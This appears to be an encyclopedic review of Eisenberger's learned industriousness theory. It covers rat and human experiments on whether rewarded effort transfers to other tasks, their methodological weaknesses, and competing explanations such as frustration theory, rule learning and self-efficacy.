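Across all the tasks, the exercised rats earned 14,593 food rewards and the controls 10,643. Laurence and colleagues report an extremely small probability that chance produced this gap, but their test treats every reward as an independent observation, even though all the rewards came from 16 rats. Their task-by-task comparison of the groups, in which the exercised rats also did better, is more informative.

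Not all of these results concern effort. In the maze with two pellets on one side and six on the other, both sides took the same amount of work, so a rat that chose the six had learned where the food was or wanted it more. The barrier and the toy are better tests of willingness to work. The exercised rats may have found the barrier easier to climb because they were fitter, though Laurence and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how far or how fast they moved in an open arena. The researchers could not rule out that exercise had improved the rats' mood or ability to learn.

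The exercise itself may have been rewarding, since the rats ran for a larger share of the free minutes each week and may have come to enjoy it. If they did not, the experiment shows that effort can raise later performance without reward, which Eisenberger's theory does not predict.

The result also shows a weakness in the 1989 choice experiment. Rats that ran five round trips per pellet got more exercise than rats that ran one, and the yoked rats with free food did not have to run. Exercise alone might therefore have changed the rats' choices. They probably ran much less than rats that spent seven weeks in a running ball, so exercise may not explain the whole effect, but the comparison with the yoked rats does not rule it out. This problem affects the experiments with heavy levers less, because pressing a lever is not much exercise.

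### Small groups and one main laboratory

The groups in these experiments were small, with around 5 to 11 rats each where the sizes are known. With five rats in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about two standard deviations, which is very large for a behavioural effect. With ten in each group, the difference still has to be about 1.3 standard deviations. Small experiments miss many real effects, and those that do find a significant effect tend to exaggerate its size. Eisenberger's review reports no group sizes for the rat experiments, so readers cannot take this into account.

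Evidence from laboratories other than Eisenberger's also covers less than the theory does. Their finding that rats rewarded for only some of their responses persist longer on a different task is reasonably well supported, despite failed replications by Rashotte and by Young and colleagues. The review cites neither failure, but it also omits the successful replication by Woods and Brooks. The results on force and on choosing harder work for more food, which only Eisenberger's theory was designed to explain, come almost entirely from his own laboratory. However, Laurence and colleagues cite research in which rewarding rodents for digging made them more persistent later.

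Rick et al. (2018) looked for transfer by giving rats access to a running wheel while food arrived intermittently, and giving a control group its food all at once. The rats then ran down a runway, first for food and later without it. The two groups did not differ in the way expected if persistence had transferred. This result counts more against frustration-based theories than against Eisenberger's, because the intermittent food did not depend on running in the wheel, and he expected free food to have no effect on industriousness however long the animal waited for it.

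## Experiments with patients, children and students, 1979 to 1985

Between 1979 and 1985, Eisenberger, his colleagues and a few other psychologists tested whether a short period of training that rewarded effort on one task could raise effort on others in hospital patients, schoolchildren and college students. Unlike laboratory rats, people come to an experiment with years of unrecorded rewards, so the training had to have an effect beyond that of their earlier experience.

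### Chores and card sorting on a psychiatric ward

In *Transfer of persistence across behaviors* (1979), Eisenberger reported two experiments he ran with four colleagues. The first involved 12 adults in hospital for depression.

Eisenberger suspected that hospital wards help keep depressed patients inactive by rewarding low effort. These patients tend to withdraw from other people, so much of their social contact comes from nurses and attendants. Staff greet them whatever they do, and praise them for small things, such as combing their hair for the first time in days.

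To get a baseline, a staff psychologist first asked each patient to sort computer punch cards. The patients knew that the work was optional and that they could stop whenever they liked. In each of four sessions, the psychologist came by every 15 minutes and thanked the patient for each new set of sorted cards.

The ward attendant then asked two groups of patients, on 8 to 10 occasions, to help with cleaning and maintenance as a favour. One group received the attendant's approval after finishing four or five chores, and the other after a single chore. A third group received the ward's ordinary care. Finally, the psychologist asked everyone to sort cards again.

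In the first test session, the patients who had done four or five chores for each word of approval sorted for much longer than at baseline, and sorted many more cards. Their advantage shrank over the next three sessions, but they stayed ahead of both other groups. The attendant gave the approval during training and the psychologist gave it for sorting, so the patients were not simply trying to please the same person.

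The twelve patients formed three groups of about four, even smaller than the groups in the rat experiments, so one or two patients who happened to be recovering could have strongly influenced the result. Eisenberger's review also presents the sorting as a multiple of each patient's baseline, so a patient who had sorted very few cards at the start could show a large gain by sorting a few more.

The two trained groups also differed in how many chores they did. If the low-effort patients did one chore per occasion, as the review suggests, they did 8 to 10 in all, while the high-effort patients did between 32 and 50. Being more active can relieve depression even when no one rewards the activity. The experiment had no group that did as many chores as the high-effort patients without having to earn approval, so it has the same weakness as the rat experiments in which the hard-working animals also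 got more exercise.

### Tokens for spelling, then mathematics

The second experiment in the 1979 paper involved 11 children whose school classed them as learning disabled. Children with this label often did as well as others on spoken intelligence tests but gave up quickly on schoolwork. The 11 children's classroom already had a token economy, in which pupils earn tokens for their work.

During training, some of the children earned a token for every four or five words they read or spelled correctly, and the others earned one for every word. The teacher then gave the whole class a 50-minute mathematics test and a handwriting assignment, and rewarded both with tokens in the usual way. During the mathematics test, the teacher's aide watched each child for ten seconds of every minute and recorded whether the child was working. The aide did not know which group each child had been in.

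The children who had needed four or five words to earn each token were working in far more of the observations, and they solved many more problems. The handwriting assignment gave similar results.

This experiment is less open to observer bias than the one on the ward, because the aide had no way to favour one group and the number of problems solved does not depend on anyone's judgement. Spelling and arithmetic are quite different skills, although the children practised both in the same room, for the same teacher and the same tokens.

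With 11 children, however, chance could have put most of the diligent ones in one group. The comparison also had no untrained group, so the easier requirement may have made some of the children less industrious.

The number of tokens could matter too. A child who needs five words to earn a token will probably earn fewer tokens than a child who needs one, unless the experimenter evens out the totals. If the five-word group had fewer tokens by the time of the mathematics test, they may have worked harder because they wanted tokens more, which would explain their effort without Eisenberger's theory.

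The paper concluded that people may differ in general persistence partly because of the effort training they accumulate in everyday life. The two experiments are compatible with this conclusion, but they followed 23 people for a short time and can show only that a little training had a temporary effect.

### College students and unrelated tasks

Nation, Cooney and Gartrell (1979) ran a human version of the experiments in which rats moved from a runway to a lever. College students moved a peg back and forth, and the researchers rewarded some of them on every trial and others on half of the trials. After a phase without reward, all the students learned to press a button that produced a reward every time. When the button stopped producing rewards, the students who had earned rewards on only half of the peg trials kept pressing for longer than the others.

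Because Eisenberger was not part of this team, the result is a useful independent check. But the researchers varied only how often they rewarded a response, as Wenrich and colleagues had with rats, so theories based on frustration can explain the result as easily as Eisenberger's can.

The 1980 anagram experiment by Eisenberger and Leonard dealt with this problem by matching the students' successes and failures, and those who had succeeded through hard thinking persisted longest on the later picture problems. *The Effects of Effort Training Over Time Using Two Different Training Methods*, a master's thesis by Ferer (1987) that reviews these experiments, describes another result from the same paper. Students who had started with unsolvable anagrams were more persistent on the picture problems, but only if those problems had solutions. Ferer treats this as a sign that repeated failure does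 harm. The result is also hard to reconcile with the theory, which gives no reason why effort that ends in failure should raise persistence on any later task.

Boyagian and Nation (1981) tested whether rewarding physical effort increases effort on mental work. They rewarded some students for pressing a pad hard and others for pressing it lightly. They then told the students that a second experiment was about to start, and a new experimenter took them to a different place and gave them anagrams. The students who had pressed hard solved the anagrams faster.

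According to Ferer, the pad was a foot pedal, and students trained to press it hard also did better on a later task of moving something back and forth, both while the task was rewarded and after the rewards stopped.

Changing the experimenter and the location removes two easy explanations. The students had little reason to think the second experimenter wanted the same thing from them as the first, and few cues from the pedal task were present when they solved the anagrams. Most other experiments with people were less careful. Ferer notes that the published reports usually omitted these details, and he assumes that most of the experiments used the same experimenter, laboratory and type of reward for training and testing.

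Solving anagrams quickly is a poor measure of effort because it depends heavily on verbal skill. Pressing hard with a foot might also wake people up, and more alert students would solve anagrams faster for a few minutes without having become more industrious. Students required to press hard may also have made more presses that were too weak to count, a problem Eisenberger had removed from his experiments with rats. He called the evidence for transfer from physical to mental work preliminary.

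### Paying children to work harder

All these experiments measured how long or how fast people worked. Eisenberger, Mitchell and Masterson (1985), in *Effort Training Increases Generalized Self-Control*, instead measured the choice that the theory describes, between a larger reward that takes more work and a smaller one that takes less. Eisenberger called a preference for the larger reward *self-control of effort*.

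The children were in second and third grade, roughly seven to nine years old. Each made ten choices between the tedious task of copying nonsense words for a larger sum of money and doing nothing for a smaller one. The wait for the smaller sum lasted as long as the copying, so choosing to copy required more willingness to work but no more patience.

Over the next several days, some of the children earned money for doing well at three demanding tasks: counting objects, remembering pictures and matching shapes. Others earned the same amount for easier versions, and a third group did none of the tasks. All the children then made the ten choices again. Those who had earned money for hard work chose to copy more often than before. The choices of the other two groups did not change.

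This is the closest human counterpart to the experiment in which rats chose between a heavy lever and a light one. It shares that experiment's main strength, which is that the participants had made the same choices before the training. The two trained groups earned equal amounts, so a shortage of money cannot explain why one group worked harder.

Eisenberger predicted that rewarding low effort makes people less willing to work hard, so the children who earned money for easy work should have chosen to copy less often than before. They did not, and the rats that had run only one trip for each pellet did not become less willing to work either. Eisenberger could reasonably reply that easy actions have already earned so many rewards in ordinary life that a few more make no difference. Even so, the experiments that measured choices before and after training support only his prediction that rewarding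 hard work increases the willingness to work, not his prediction that rewarding easy work reduces it.

The children may also have been trying to please the researchers. After several days of earning money from adults for working hard, a child could reasonably conclude that these adults wanted her to choose the harder option. Rats do not reason this way, so the similar result in rats is some evidence against this explanation. The children's result would still be stronger if an adult who was not involved in the training had offered the choices.

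### Cheating on impossible anagrams

Eisenberger and Masterson extended the theory to honesty in 1983. Cheating, lying and stealing are often ways of getting something without the work it normally takes. If reward for hard work makes effort less unpleasant, it should also make dishonesty less tempting.

The researchers gave one group of college students difficult mathematical and perceptual problems, a second group easier versions, and a third no training. All the students then tried to solve a series of anagrams, with so little time for each word that success was almost impossible. The researchers asked them to work silently, saying that speaking interfered with the task. When the time for each word ran out, the students saw the answer and marked a plus sign if they had already found it, or a zero if they had not. They never had to write down a solution, so cheating must have looked easy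 and safe, but the researchers could gauge it by counting the improbable successes.

Most of the students cheated, but those who had solved difficult problems beforehand falsely claimed fewer anagrams than students in either of the other groups.

Eisenberger's review is inconsistent about the training. It first describes mathematics problems and perceptual identifications, as above, but its report of the result refers to students who had solved "difficult anagrams". Ferer calls the training a perceptual task. A later experiment supports the review's first description. In *Effects of social values, effort training, and goal structure on task persistence*, Kuhlman, Eisenberger and Cotterell (1992) trained students on mathematics and perceptual problems and then tested them on a difficult anagram task. The phrase "difficult anagrams" in the review therefore probably names the test by mistake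 instead of the training.

The students trained on mathematics and pictures, which taught them nothing about how long a hard anagram takes, so the result is a case of far transfer. The finding would be much less interesting if they had trained on anagrams. They would then have known how long a hard one takes, and might have claimed fewer successes because they realised that more would look ridiculous.

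Counting claims is a crude way to measure cheating, because a student might occasionally solve an anagram in time. But this should have worked against the finding. If hard training made students try harder, they would have solved slightly more anagrams honestly and so marked more plus signs.

The theory predicts the result only if cheating has some drawback of its own, such as guilt. Eisenberger accepted that people with a history of rewarded effort still prefer the easier of two routes to the same reward. A false plus sign looks the same as an honest one and takes no work, so on that principle alone an industrious student should cheat like anyone else. A student who feels slightly guilty about cheating will still cheat if she finds the anagrams very unpleasant, but if training makes the work less unpleasant, the same guilt may be enough to keep her honest.

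Eisenberger offered another explanation, based on Walter Mischel's research on how children wait for treats. The children gave up sooner when the treat was in front of them, or when the researchers asked them to imagine eating it. Thinking about a reward makes waiting harder, and keeping busy makes it easier. Eisenberger suggested that people who mind effort less become absorbed in the work, so they spend less time thinking about the goal and feel less tempted to reach it dishonestly. Researchers cannot tell from the number of false claims whether the trained students were absorbed in the anagrams, less averse to them, or less worried about failing after solving some hard problems.

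Eisenberger and Shank obtained a similar result in 1985, using a different way of detecting cheating. They also divided the students into high and low scorers on a work ethic questionnaire. The students then received high-effort training, low-effort training or no training.

Among the untrained students, those with a weak work ethic resisted cheating for about half as long as those with a strong one. Among the trained students, the two groups did not differ significantly. Ferer, whose thesis gives these details, took this to mean that the training had mattered more than the students' existing attitudes.

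His evidence is too weak for that conclusion. One group can show a significant gap and another a non-significant gap by chance, even when the true gaps are the same size. To show that training narrows the gap, the researchers would have to compare the gaps directly, in groups large enough to measure them well. The gap also disappeared after low-effort training, which is odd because the theory predicts that such training should leave people with a weak work ethic at least as inclined to cheat as before.

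Ferer suggested that the students' past had so little influence because the laboratory was too unfamiliar to remind them of earlier work. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the untrained students sat in the same laboratory and their attitudes to work made a large difference.

The study is also limited in what it can show about the origin of industriousness, because the researchers assigned the training but only measured work ethic, using a questionnaire. People who value hard work may also disapprove of cheating for religious or family reasons. A history of rewarded effort could produce both attitudes, but the experiment did not test this.

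### A failed test with thirteen-year-olds

In most of Eisenberger's experiments with people, participants had one fairly short training session and took the test immediately afterwards. A general readiness to work hard ought to last longer than that. Ferer therefore trained 96 Grade 8 students from three Canadian middle schools over two days. Eisenberger's group had studied younger children and adults, but not adolescents.

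On one day, half the students solved easy problems and half solved hard ones. They added two-digit or six-digit numbers in their heads, found one city or five on a map, and made one or four short words from the letters of a longer word. On the other day, all the students did both easy and hard tangrams, puzzles made of geometric pieces. The only reward was hearing that an answer was correct or good. After the second session, the students wrote a short opinion on how teachers could get students to work harder.

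The hard problems took students an average of 22.7 minutes, against 8.3 for the easy ones, and students made about seven times as many mistakes in the additions. But the extra work did not carry over to the writing. Averaged across the groups in the thesis, the 48 students given hard problems wrote 63 words each and the 48 given easy problems wrote 66. Two judges also scored the quality of the ideas, giving the students with hard problems an average of 9.8 and those with easy problems 10.7. None of the training effects Ferer predicted was statistically significant.

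Failure may be part of the reason. Eisenberger's theory requires that the hard work succeed, and among the students given hard problems, those who made more mistakes in the additions tended to write less (a correlation of −0.31). But weaker students might do worse at both tasks regardless of the training. Praise from a stranger may also be a weaker reward than food or money, although approval seemed to be enough for the patients on the ward.

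The writing task was a noisy measure. Teachers had rated how much and how well each student usually wrote, but their ratings did not significantly predict what the students wrote for Ferer. Students also varied so much that a comparison of two groups of 48 could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 words or more. Eisenberger's group had found gaps of 10 to 27 words in the essay experiments with college students that showed an effect. The thesis is therefore evidence against a large effect in adolescents, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

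Even so, its evidence deserves about as much weight as the early successes, which often rested on far fewer people. None of the researchers in this period registered their predictions and analyses before collecting data, which psychologists began doing decades later. They could measure time spent, cards sorted and problems solved, and then emphasise whichever measure best supported their predictions. Ferer listed twelve predictions and reported the result of each, but he did so in a master's thesis. Few such null results reached the journals, so readers cannot tell from the published experiments how many others there were.

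## What widens or narrows the transfer

Ferer's null result is less damaging to the theory than it seems, because the theory predicts that training will carry over to some tasks more than others. Eisenberger assumed that effort gains its reward value in a particular setting, so that value depends partly on features such as the room, the person giving the reward and the type of problem. The more of these features a new task shares with the training, the more transfer there should be. A girl whose mathematics teacher has praised her for doing hard sums should work harder in that teacher's science lesson than at football practice with a stranger.

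The equation from the earlier example can include this. Let *s* be the similarity between the training and the new task, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). On the new task, the rat minds each unit of effort by

a = 0.25 − s × w

where *w* is again the reward value that effort gained in training. The rule is only an illustration, like the numbers. After 17 pairings of effort with food, *w* is 0.10. The rat chooses the heavy lever once *a* falls below 0.20, so *s* has to be above 0.5. If *s* is 0.4, the rat minds effort less than it used to but still presses the light lever, and an experimenter who records only its choices will see no transfer. More training helps up to a point. Because *w* never exceeds 0.12, no amount of training will change the choice if *s* is below about 0.42.

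This flexibility also makes it easy to explain away a failed experiment, so experiments that vary the conditions for transfer are a better test. Eisenberger and his colleagues published several between 1982 and 1990. Eisenberger's review does not give their group sizes, so it is hard to judge how reliable the results are.

### Several kinds of hard problem

Eisenberger, Masterson and McDermitt (1982) tested whether training on several kinds of hard problem produces more transfer than training on one kind. They trained college women on anagrams, mathematics problems, picture comparisons or a mixture of all three, and gave every group the same total number of problems. The students then wrote a short essay. Those who had solved hard problems of all three kinds wrote the longest essays, and the best ones for their length.

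Extra training does not explain the mixed group's extra transfer, since those students had less practice at each kind of problem. On Eisenberger's account, the transfer came from pairing effort with success in the presence of more features, some of which the essay was likely to share. The worked example shows how a fixed amount of training could produce more transfer when spread across settings. Eighteen pairings in one setting raise *w* to about 0.10. Six pairings in each of three settings raise it to only about 0.056 in each, but those values add up to 0.17, because early pairings raise *w* the most. Effort on an essay that slightly resembled all three kinds of problem might increase because of all three. Developers who train AI systems by reward face a similar choice between more training on one task and training on many.

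Varied work is also less boring, which might be part of the reason students wrote more after it, but not all of it. Ferer reports that students averaged 103 words after hard problems of all three kinds and 93 after easy ones.

Ferer's other figures suggest that variety is not essential. Among students who trained on only one kind of problem, the hard-problem group wrote 98 words and the easy-problem group 97, but these students had already written an essay before the training. When the researchers repeated the experiment without that first essay, the hard-problem group wrote 110 words and the easy-problem group 85. One kind of hard problem was therefore enough to produce transfer, and the gap was larger than after mixed training. Ferer does not say whether the mixed groups had written a first essay, so the two gaps may not be comparable.

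A student who has just written an essay probably has a fixed idea of how long the next one should be. A baseline makes the rat experiments more convincing, but in the essay experiment it may have hidden the transfer. Baselines don't always do this, since the children offered money to copy nonsense words had one and still changed their choices. If prior experience of a task does weaken transfer to it, effort training will influence familiar everyday tasks less than new ones.

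The 1982 paper also suggested that the students had learned a rule that high effort "is required for satisfactory performance, whatever the academic task". Success on three kinds of problem is better evidence for such a rule than success on one. But learning a rule is a different process from conditioning, and it does not require effort to become less unpleasant.

As evidence from outside the laboratory, Eisenberger cites questionnaires and case studies of exceptionally hard-working employees. Almost all had a childhood in which strong rewards encouraged hard work on a variety of tasks. He reports no comparison with ordinary employees, many of whom may have had similar childhoods. People who take pride in working hard may also remember their upbringing in a way that fits their view of themselves.

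### The person who sets the work

In a 1983 experiment by Eisenberger, McDermitt, Masterson and Over, two people took turns asking college students to find differences between pairs of cartoon drawings. One asked for five differences in each pair and the other for one. One of the two then asked the student to write a short essay. Students wrote an average of 102 words for the person who had asked for five differences and 75 for the other, according to Ferer. The essays for the more demanding person were also better for their length.

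Every student had worked for both people, so the two groups had the same history of rewarded effort. If that history had only changed how industrious the students were in general, they would have written equally long essays for either person. The difference in essay length must therefore have come from who was asking.

Eisenberger concluded that each person had become a cue for a certain level of effort. Psychologists call this stimulus control, meaning that a learned behaviour appears mainly when the cues from training are present. He expected parents, friends and teachers to become cues in the same way. A child would find hard work less unpleasant when asked by someone who had regularly rewarded it, and more unpleasant when asked by someone permissive.

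A simpler explanation is that the students may have learned how much each person considered enough and supplied that amount, without any change in how effort felt, as people with two managers often do. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Eisenberger does not mention an untrained group that would show whether the demanding person raised students' effort or the lenient one lowered it.

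On either explanation, if the same researcher ran the training and the test in other experiments with people, some of the apparent transfer may come from participants knowing what that researcher expected. Boyagian and Nation's experiment and the one on the psychiatric ward are therefore stronger evidence, because they found transfer even though a different person ran the test.

Ferer tried to make a binder and a folder serve as cues. Half of each student's problems came from a black binder of "student questions" and half from a white folder of "examiner questions". On the tangram day, one set contained only hard puzzles and the other only easy ones. On the other day, both sets contained problems of the same difficulty. The sheet for the final written opinion came from either the binder or the folder.

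Students whose sheet came from a set that had been hard on both days averaged about 50 words, and those whose set had been easy on both days averaged about 60. The theory predicts the opposite, but the difference was not statistically significant. When a set had been hard on one day and easy on the other, Ferer expected students' effort to match the difficulty of the tangram training, because the 1983 experiment with two people had produced a larger gap than the 1982 experiment with varied problems. He found no reliable difference between the two methods.

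The cue, a folder's colour and label, may have been too weak. Among the students Ferer asked, 88% of those who had just done the tangrams had noticed that one set was harder, compared with 56% of those who had done them the day before. He suggested that a person would be a more concrete cue. If the effect fades this quickly whenever the cue is unremarkable, it will be hard to produce in a classroom, where most objects accompany both easy and hard work.

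### What children call the work

People can also connect two situations by giving them the same name. A boy who thinks of a memory exercise as school work may be more likely to apply what he learned from it to his homework than one who thinks of it as a game with pictures.

Eisenberger tested this in 1990 with children who earned money for remembering pictures. One group had to remember only a few pictures to be paid, and three had to remember many. He taught two of these three to explain their results to themselves, first aloud and then silently. After a success, one of these groups said that they did well at remembering pictures when they tried hard. The other said, "When I try hard, I do well in all my school work." After a failure, each group said the opposite, blaming a lack of effort.

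All the children then chose to write either many nonsense words for a large reward or a few for a small one. Those who had learned the broad statement chose the harder option more often than any of the other three groups.

The comparison between the two groups with statements is the most useful part of the design. Both had done the same demanding task and learned to credit their successes to effort. They differed only in how widely the statement applied, so talking about effort cannot by itself explain the result.

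However, copying words closely resembles school work, so the broad statement nearly described the test. An adult had also taught the children to say that trying hard pays off at school, and some may have chosen the harder option because they thought the adult wanted them to. Eisenberger does not report whether the group that remembered many pictures without any statements did better than the group that remembered few. If it did not, the training transferred only when paired with the right statements, which would make the effect in children much less automatic than conditioning suggests.

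The 1979 experiments with rats show that transfer does not require language. In people, though, language could extend transfer well beyond tasks that physically resemble each other, and it could also narrow it. A child who decides that she is "a maths person" may learn from her success at algebra that effort is rewarded in mathematics, but not that it would also help with her history essays.

### Accuracy and speed

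A teacher who rewards careful reading probably wants careful work in other subjects, not just more work. Eisenberger, Mitchell and colleagues (1984) predicted in *Accuracy versus speed in the generalized effort of learning-disabled children* that people learn which aspect of their performance earns the reward and put most of their extra effort on later tasks into that aspect.

In one study, children earned points for reading aloud accurately, for reading aloud fast or just for finishing. Later they drew pictures and made up stories. Those rewarded for accuracy produced more accurate drawings and stories than the other two groups, and those rewarded for speed made up their stories faster than the other two. The training had been monotonous, and Eisenberger took the result to mean that rewarding effort on dull work can improve work that children find interesting.

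According to the theory, the sensations of different kinds of effort are partly interchangeable, so rewarding accuracy should also increase speed a little. Eisenberger's review reports that each kind of training affected its own kind of performance most, but not whether it affected the other at all. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the sensations differ than that they are similar. Better evidence for similarity comes from the rats that became more willing to press a heavy lever after running for their food. In the 1982 experiments, college students also wrote longer essays, and better ones for their length, after complex problems, even though the problems had not singled out length or quality.

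The children may also have learned a standard instead of a willingness to work. Reading accurately often means reading slowly, so a child who gets points for accuracy learns that careful work counts here. She could apply this standard to a drawing without finding effort any less unpleasant. The results for accuracy and speed show that reward taught the children something that reached beyond reading, but they are weaker evidence that it made effort in general less unpleasant.

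### Working and waiting

People often use "self-control" to mean both doing tedious work and waiting patiently, and studying for an exam takes both. If rewarding effort taught people to put up with anything that stands between them and a reward, training in one should improve the other.

Eisenberger and Adornetto (1986) tested this with four groups of children, one for each combination of easy or hard work and quick or delayed rewards. The researchers then measured how often the children chose a larger reward that took more work, and how often they chose a larger reward that came later.

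The experiment varied task difficulty and reward delay separately, so it could measure the effect of each. Hard training made the children more willing to work, and long delays made them more willing to wait. Hard training had no measurable effect on their willingness to wait, nor did long delays affect their willingness to work measurably.

The results with rats were similar. In a 1982 study by Eisenberger, Masterson and Lowman, long waits between deliveries of food made rats more willing to wait for a larger reward, but having to make many responses did not. Waiting also did not make the yoked rats in the 1989 experiment more willing to work. Other research suggests that work and waiting can add to each other, since Grossbard and Mazur (1986) found that pigeons chose a larger, later reward less often when they also had to work for it.

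Eisenberger concluded that the two kinds of self-control, working hard and waiting for a reward, develop largely separately. Someone who has often earned quick rewards for hard work might therefore volunteer for overtime but struggle to save the money. This separation supports his theory, which says that only active effort gains value when reward follows it. But the evidence is that researchers looked for transfer between the two and did not find it, and small experiments can miss modest effects. A safer conclusion is that training in hard work increases effort much more than willingness to wait.

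In *Investigating the Effect of Rewarding Effort on Delayed Gratification*, Oberhollenzer (2026) tested whether rewarding effort makes adults more willing to wait for a larger reward. Students in Vienna did the N-back memory task for money. One group's pay depended on the effort indicated by their heart activity, and the other's on their accuracy. Everyone then did unpaid addition problems and answered nine questions about whether they would prefer a smaller sum today or a larger one later.

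Among the 113 students who had answered the same questions a week before, and after adjustment for those earlier answers, students paid for effort chose the smaller, immediate sum 23% of the time and students paid for accuracy chose it 26% of the time. The difference was not significant (p = 0.26). Both groups became slightly more impatient over the session.

This result fits the idea that work and waiting are separate, but it is not a strong test of it. The two groups also did not differ reliably in effort on the unpaid additions (p = 0.37), so there was no sign that the training had raised even effort. Everyone had been paid for a demanding task, so both groups had received some reward for hard thinking. Oberhollenzer also excluded 32 students from the effort group because they had earned less than two euros, but applied no matching rule to the other group, which makes the groups less comparable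 than random assignment would have left them.

### How general the disposition is

The experiments do not support the idea that learned industriousness makes a person work harder at everything. After identical training, students wrote 27 more words for one person than for another, and children who had learned to work hard for rewards did not become better at waiting for them.

The disposition also extends beyond the behavior that earned the reward. The children who read accurately later drew more accurately, and the students who compared cartoons wrote longer essays, although neither group had been rewarded for the new activity during training.

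The evidence fits a disposition to work hard that carries over to new tasks, depending on how people see those tasks. People are more likely to work hard at an unfamiliar task when someone who has rewarded hard work asks them to do it, when they put the task in the same category as work that has been rewarded, and when it calls for the kind of effort that earned the reward. Industriousness can therefore be *domain-general* in the sense that it carries over from one activity to another, while still depending on the situation. This fits studies that Eisenberger cites, in which people were moderately consistent in how hard they worked across time and situations.

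Even this limited generality may be an overestimate. In the experiments with people on variety, cues, labels, and accuracy and speed, every transfer task was something a student might do at a desk, such as writing an essay, drawing a picture or copying words. A person who has learned that hard work is rewarded in school could do well on all of them and still avoid effort at home or in a job. Apart from Ferer's attempt to compare variety with cues, the experiments also varied these conditions one at a time. They provide little evidence about how much transfer would remain if the person, the category and the kind of effort all changed at once, as they do when someone leaves school and starts work.

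## Other explanations of the same results

The transfer experiments recorded only behavior, from which Eisenberger inferred that training had made effort less unpleasant for animals and people. But a rat may also press a heavy lever because it has got used to frustration, has learned that hard work brings rewards, or now values food more. In his review, Eisenberger discussed most of these possibilities and accepted that some might add to the effect, but argued that none could replace his theory.

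### Getting used to frustration

Abram Amsel's theory explains why animals that have earned food only some of the time keep going after the food stops. A rat that expects food at the end of a runway feels frustrated when there is none, and it soon starts to feel some of that frustration on the way. At first this slows the rat down. But because it sometimes finds food after running while frustrated, it learns to keep running when it expects disappointment. A rat that has always found food never learns this, so it gives up sooner.

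In 1972 Amsel extended the theory to anything that disrupts behaviour. An animal that keeps working for a reward despite a disturbance becomes less bothered by that disturbance and by similar ones. Paul Wong thought that animals learn a general strategy of trying when they expect to be frustrated. Both ideas predict that persistence will carry over from one task to another.

Eisenberger's main evidence against these explanations is that working and waiting have separate effects. If rats learned to cope with anything that stands between them and a reward, long waits for food should make them more willing to press a heavy lever, but the waits did not have this effect in the 1989 experiment.

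This counts against Chen and Amsel's 1982 version of the theory, the broadest one, in which coping with any obstacle helps with every other. It counts less against Amsel's 1972 version, in which coping with one disturbance helps only with similar ones, because working and waiting could disturb an animal in different ways.

Eisenberger argued similarly about the children who earned points for reading fast and later made up stories faster. To explain why their speed improved more than their accuracy, he said, Amsel would have to assume that frustration over speed differs from frustration over accuracy. But Eisenberger has to assume that effort at speed feels different from effort at accuracy, and neither theorist had an independent measure of these feelings.

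The lever-force experiments are a better test. The rats with heavy levers made as many presses per pellet as their partners with light ones, so they were disappointed about as often. Wong's strategy of trying despite frustration therefore does not explain why they would run more later. Amsel's 1972 theory can explain the result if pressing hard is itself a disturbance that rats get used to. But that version is almost the same as Eisenberger's theory, because it is hard to tell an animal that is less bothered by effort from one that finds effort less unpleasant.

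Chen and Amsel found that rats that had got used to electric shocks later kept responding for longer after their food stopped. Amsel's frustration theory predicts this, while Eisenberger's theory predicts it only if getting used to shocks takes voluntary effort.

In the other finding, by Pavlik and Carlton in 1965, animals earned food for every lever press under one light and for only some presses under another. When the food stopped, they pressed faster under the first light. Eisenberger's theory predicts the opposite, because a cue for hard work should make effort less unpleasant. He suggested that the animals were reacting to the contrast between frequent and infrequent reward. He also pointed out that animals trained under both schedules still persisted longer than animals rewarded for every press throughout. That is consistent with his claim that persistence transfers, but his prediction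 about cues failed in this case.

### Learning that hard work pays

O. H. Mowrer and Jones proposed in 1945 that a rat that has to press several times for each pellet comes to treat the whole series as one act. If two rats both give up after 20 acts without food, a rat whose act is a single press makes 20 presses, and a rat whose act is a series of five makes 100. This explains persistence at the same lever without assuming any change in how pressing feels.

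In 1990, the psychologist Howard Rachlin suggested to Eisenberger how the idea might explain why effort carries over to other tasks. An animal that has had to make many responses for each reward may form a general concept that rewards require sustained activity and apply it to whatever it does next.

Eisenberger replied with the lever-force experiments. The rats with heavy levers needed no more presses or time than their partners, so their training could not have taught them that food takes longer to earn. This answers Rachlin's suggestion as he stated it, but a rat might still learn a wider rule, that food requires hard work of any kind.

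Eisenberger used the choice experiments to argue against this wider rule. A rule about what earns food is useful to a rat that does not know what reward a task gives. The rats in the 1989 experiment already knew the reward from each lever, so they could learn nothing new from the rule, yet they switched to the heavy lever.

This reply largely succeeds for rats. It doesn't rule out that they had learned to take the harder option regardless of the reward, but the runway training never gave them a choice between easy and hard work, so it is hard to see how they would have learned this.

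The reply is weaker for people. The children who chose to copy nonsense words also knew exactly what reward each option gave, but they may have been trying to please the researchers. Rule-following explains other results with people at least as well as conditioning does. For example, students wrote longer essays for the person who had demanded more of them, although every student had done the same work beforehand. Later research raises the related possibility that people learn to prefer settings where demanding work has been rewarded, rather than effort itself.

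Rule learning could be separated from conditioning by having a credible person tell people that easy work now earns the same reward as hard work. Someone who works hard because of a rule should stop immediately, while a conditioned change in how effort feels should fade slowly. Eisenberger does not describe any experiment that tried this. He concluded that rule learning "may well supplement" the conditioning process, which seems right for rats but too cautious for people.

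### Confidence and control

Albert Bandura argued that people's confidence in their abilities, which he called self-efficacy, affects which activities they choose, how hard they try and how long they persist. Success at a difficult task raises this confidence, and the gain can spread to other situations. A student who has just solved hard anagrams might therefore work longer at picture problems because she expects to solve them, even if she finds the work as unpleasant as before.

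Some evidence links confidence to effort. In 1965, Mischel and Staub offered adolescents a choice between a small immediate reward and a larger one for solving a difficult problem. Those who generally expected to succeed chose the problem more often. Eisenberger granted that conditioning theories do not explain such findings.

His best counterexample is that children became more willing to copy nonsense words for a larger sum after earning money for hard work. Every child had copied the words successfully before the training, so none had reason to doubt they could do it. The task was tedious rather than difficult, and people can refuse a task they know they can do because it is too unpleasant.

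That is a strong argument against confidence in one's skill as the explanation. It is weaker against confidence in one's endurance, since a child might know that she can copy words but doubt that she can keep going for ten rounds. The experiment is also unusual in using a test that everyone could pass. Most studies with students trained them on hard problems and tested them on essays or anagrams, where confidence in their ability could have helped, so those studies cannot separate Bandura's explanation from Eisenberger's.

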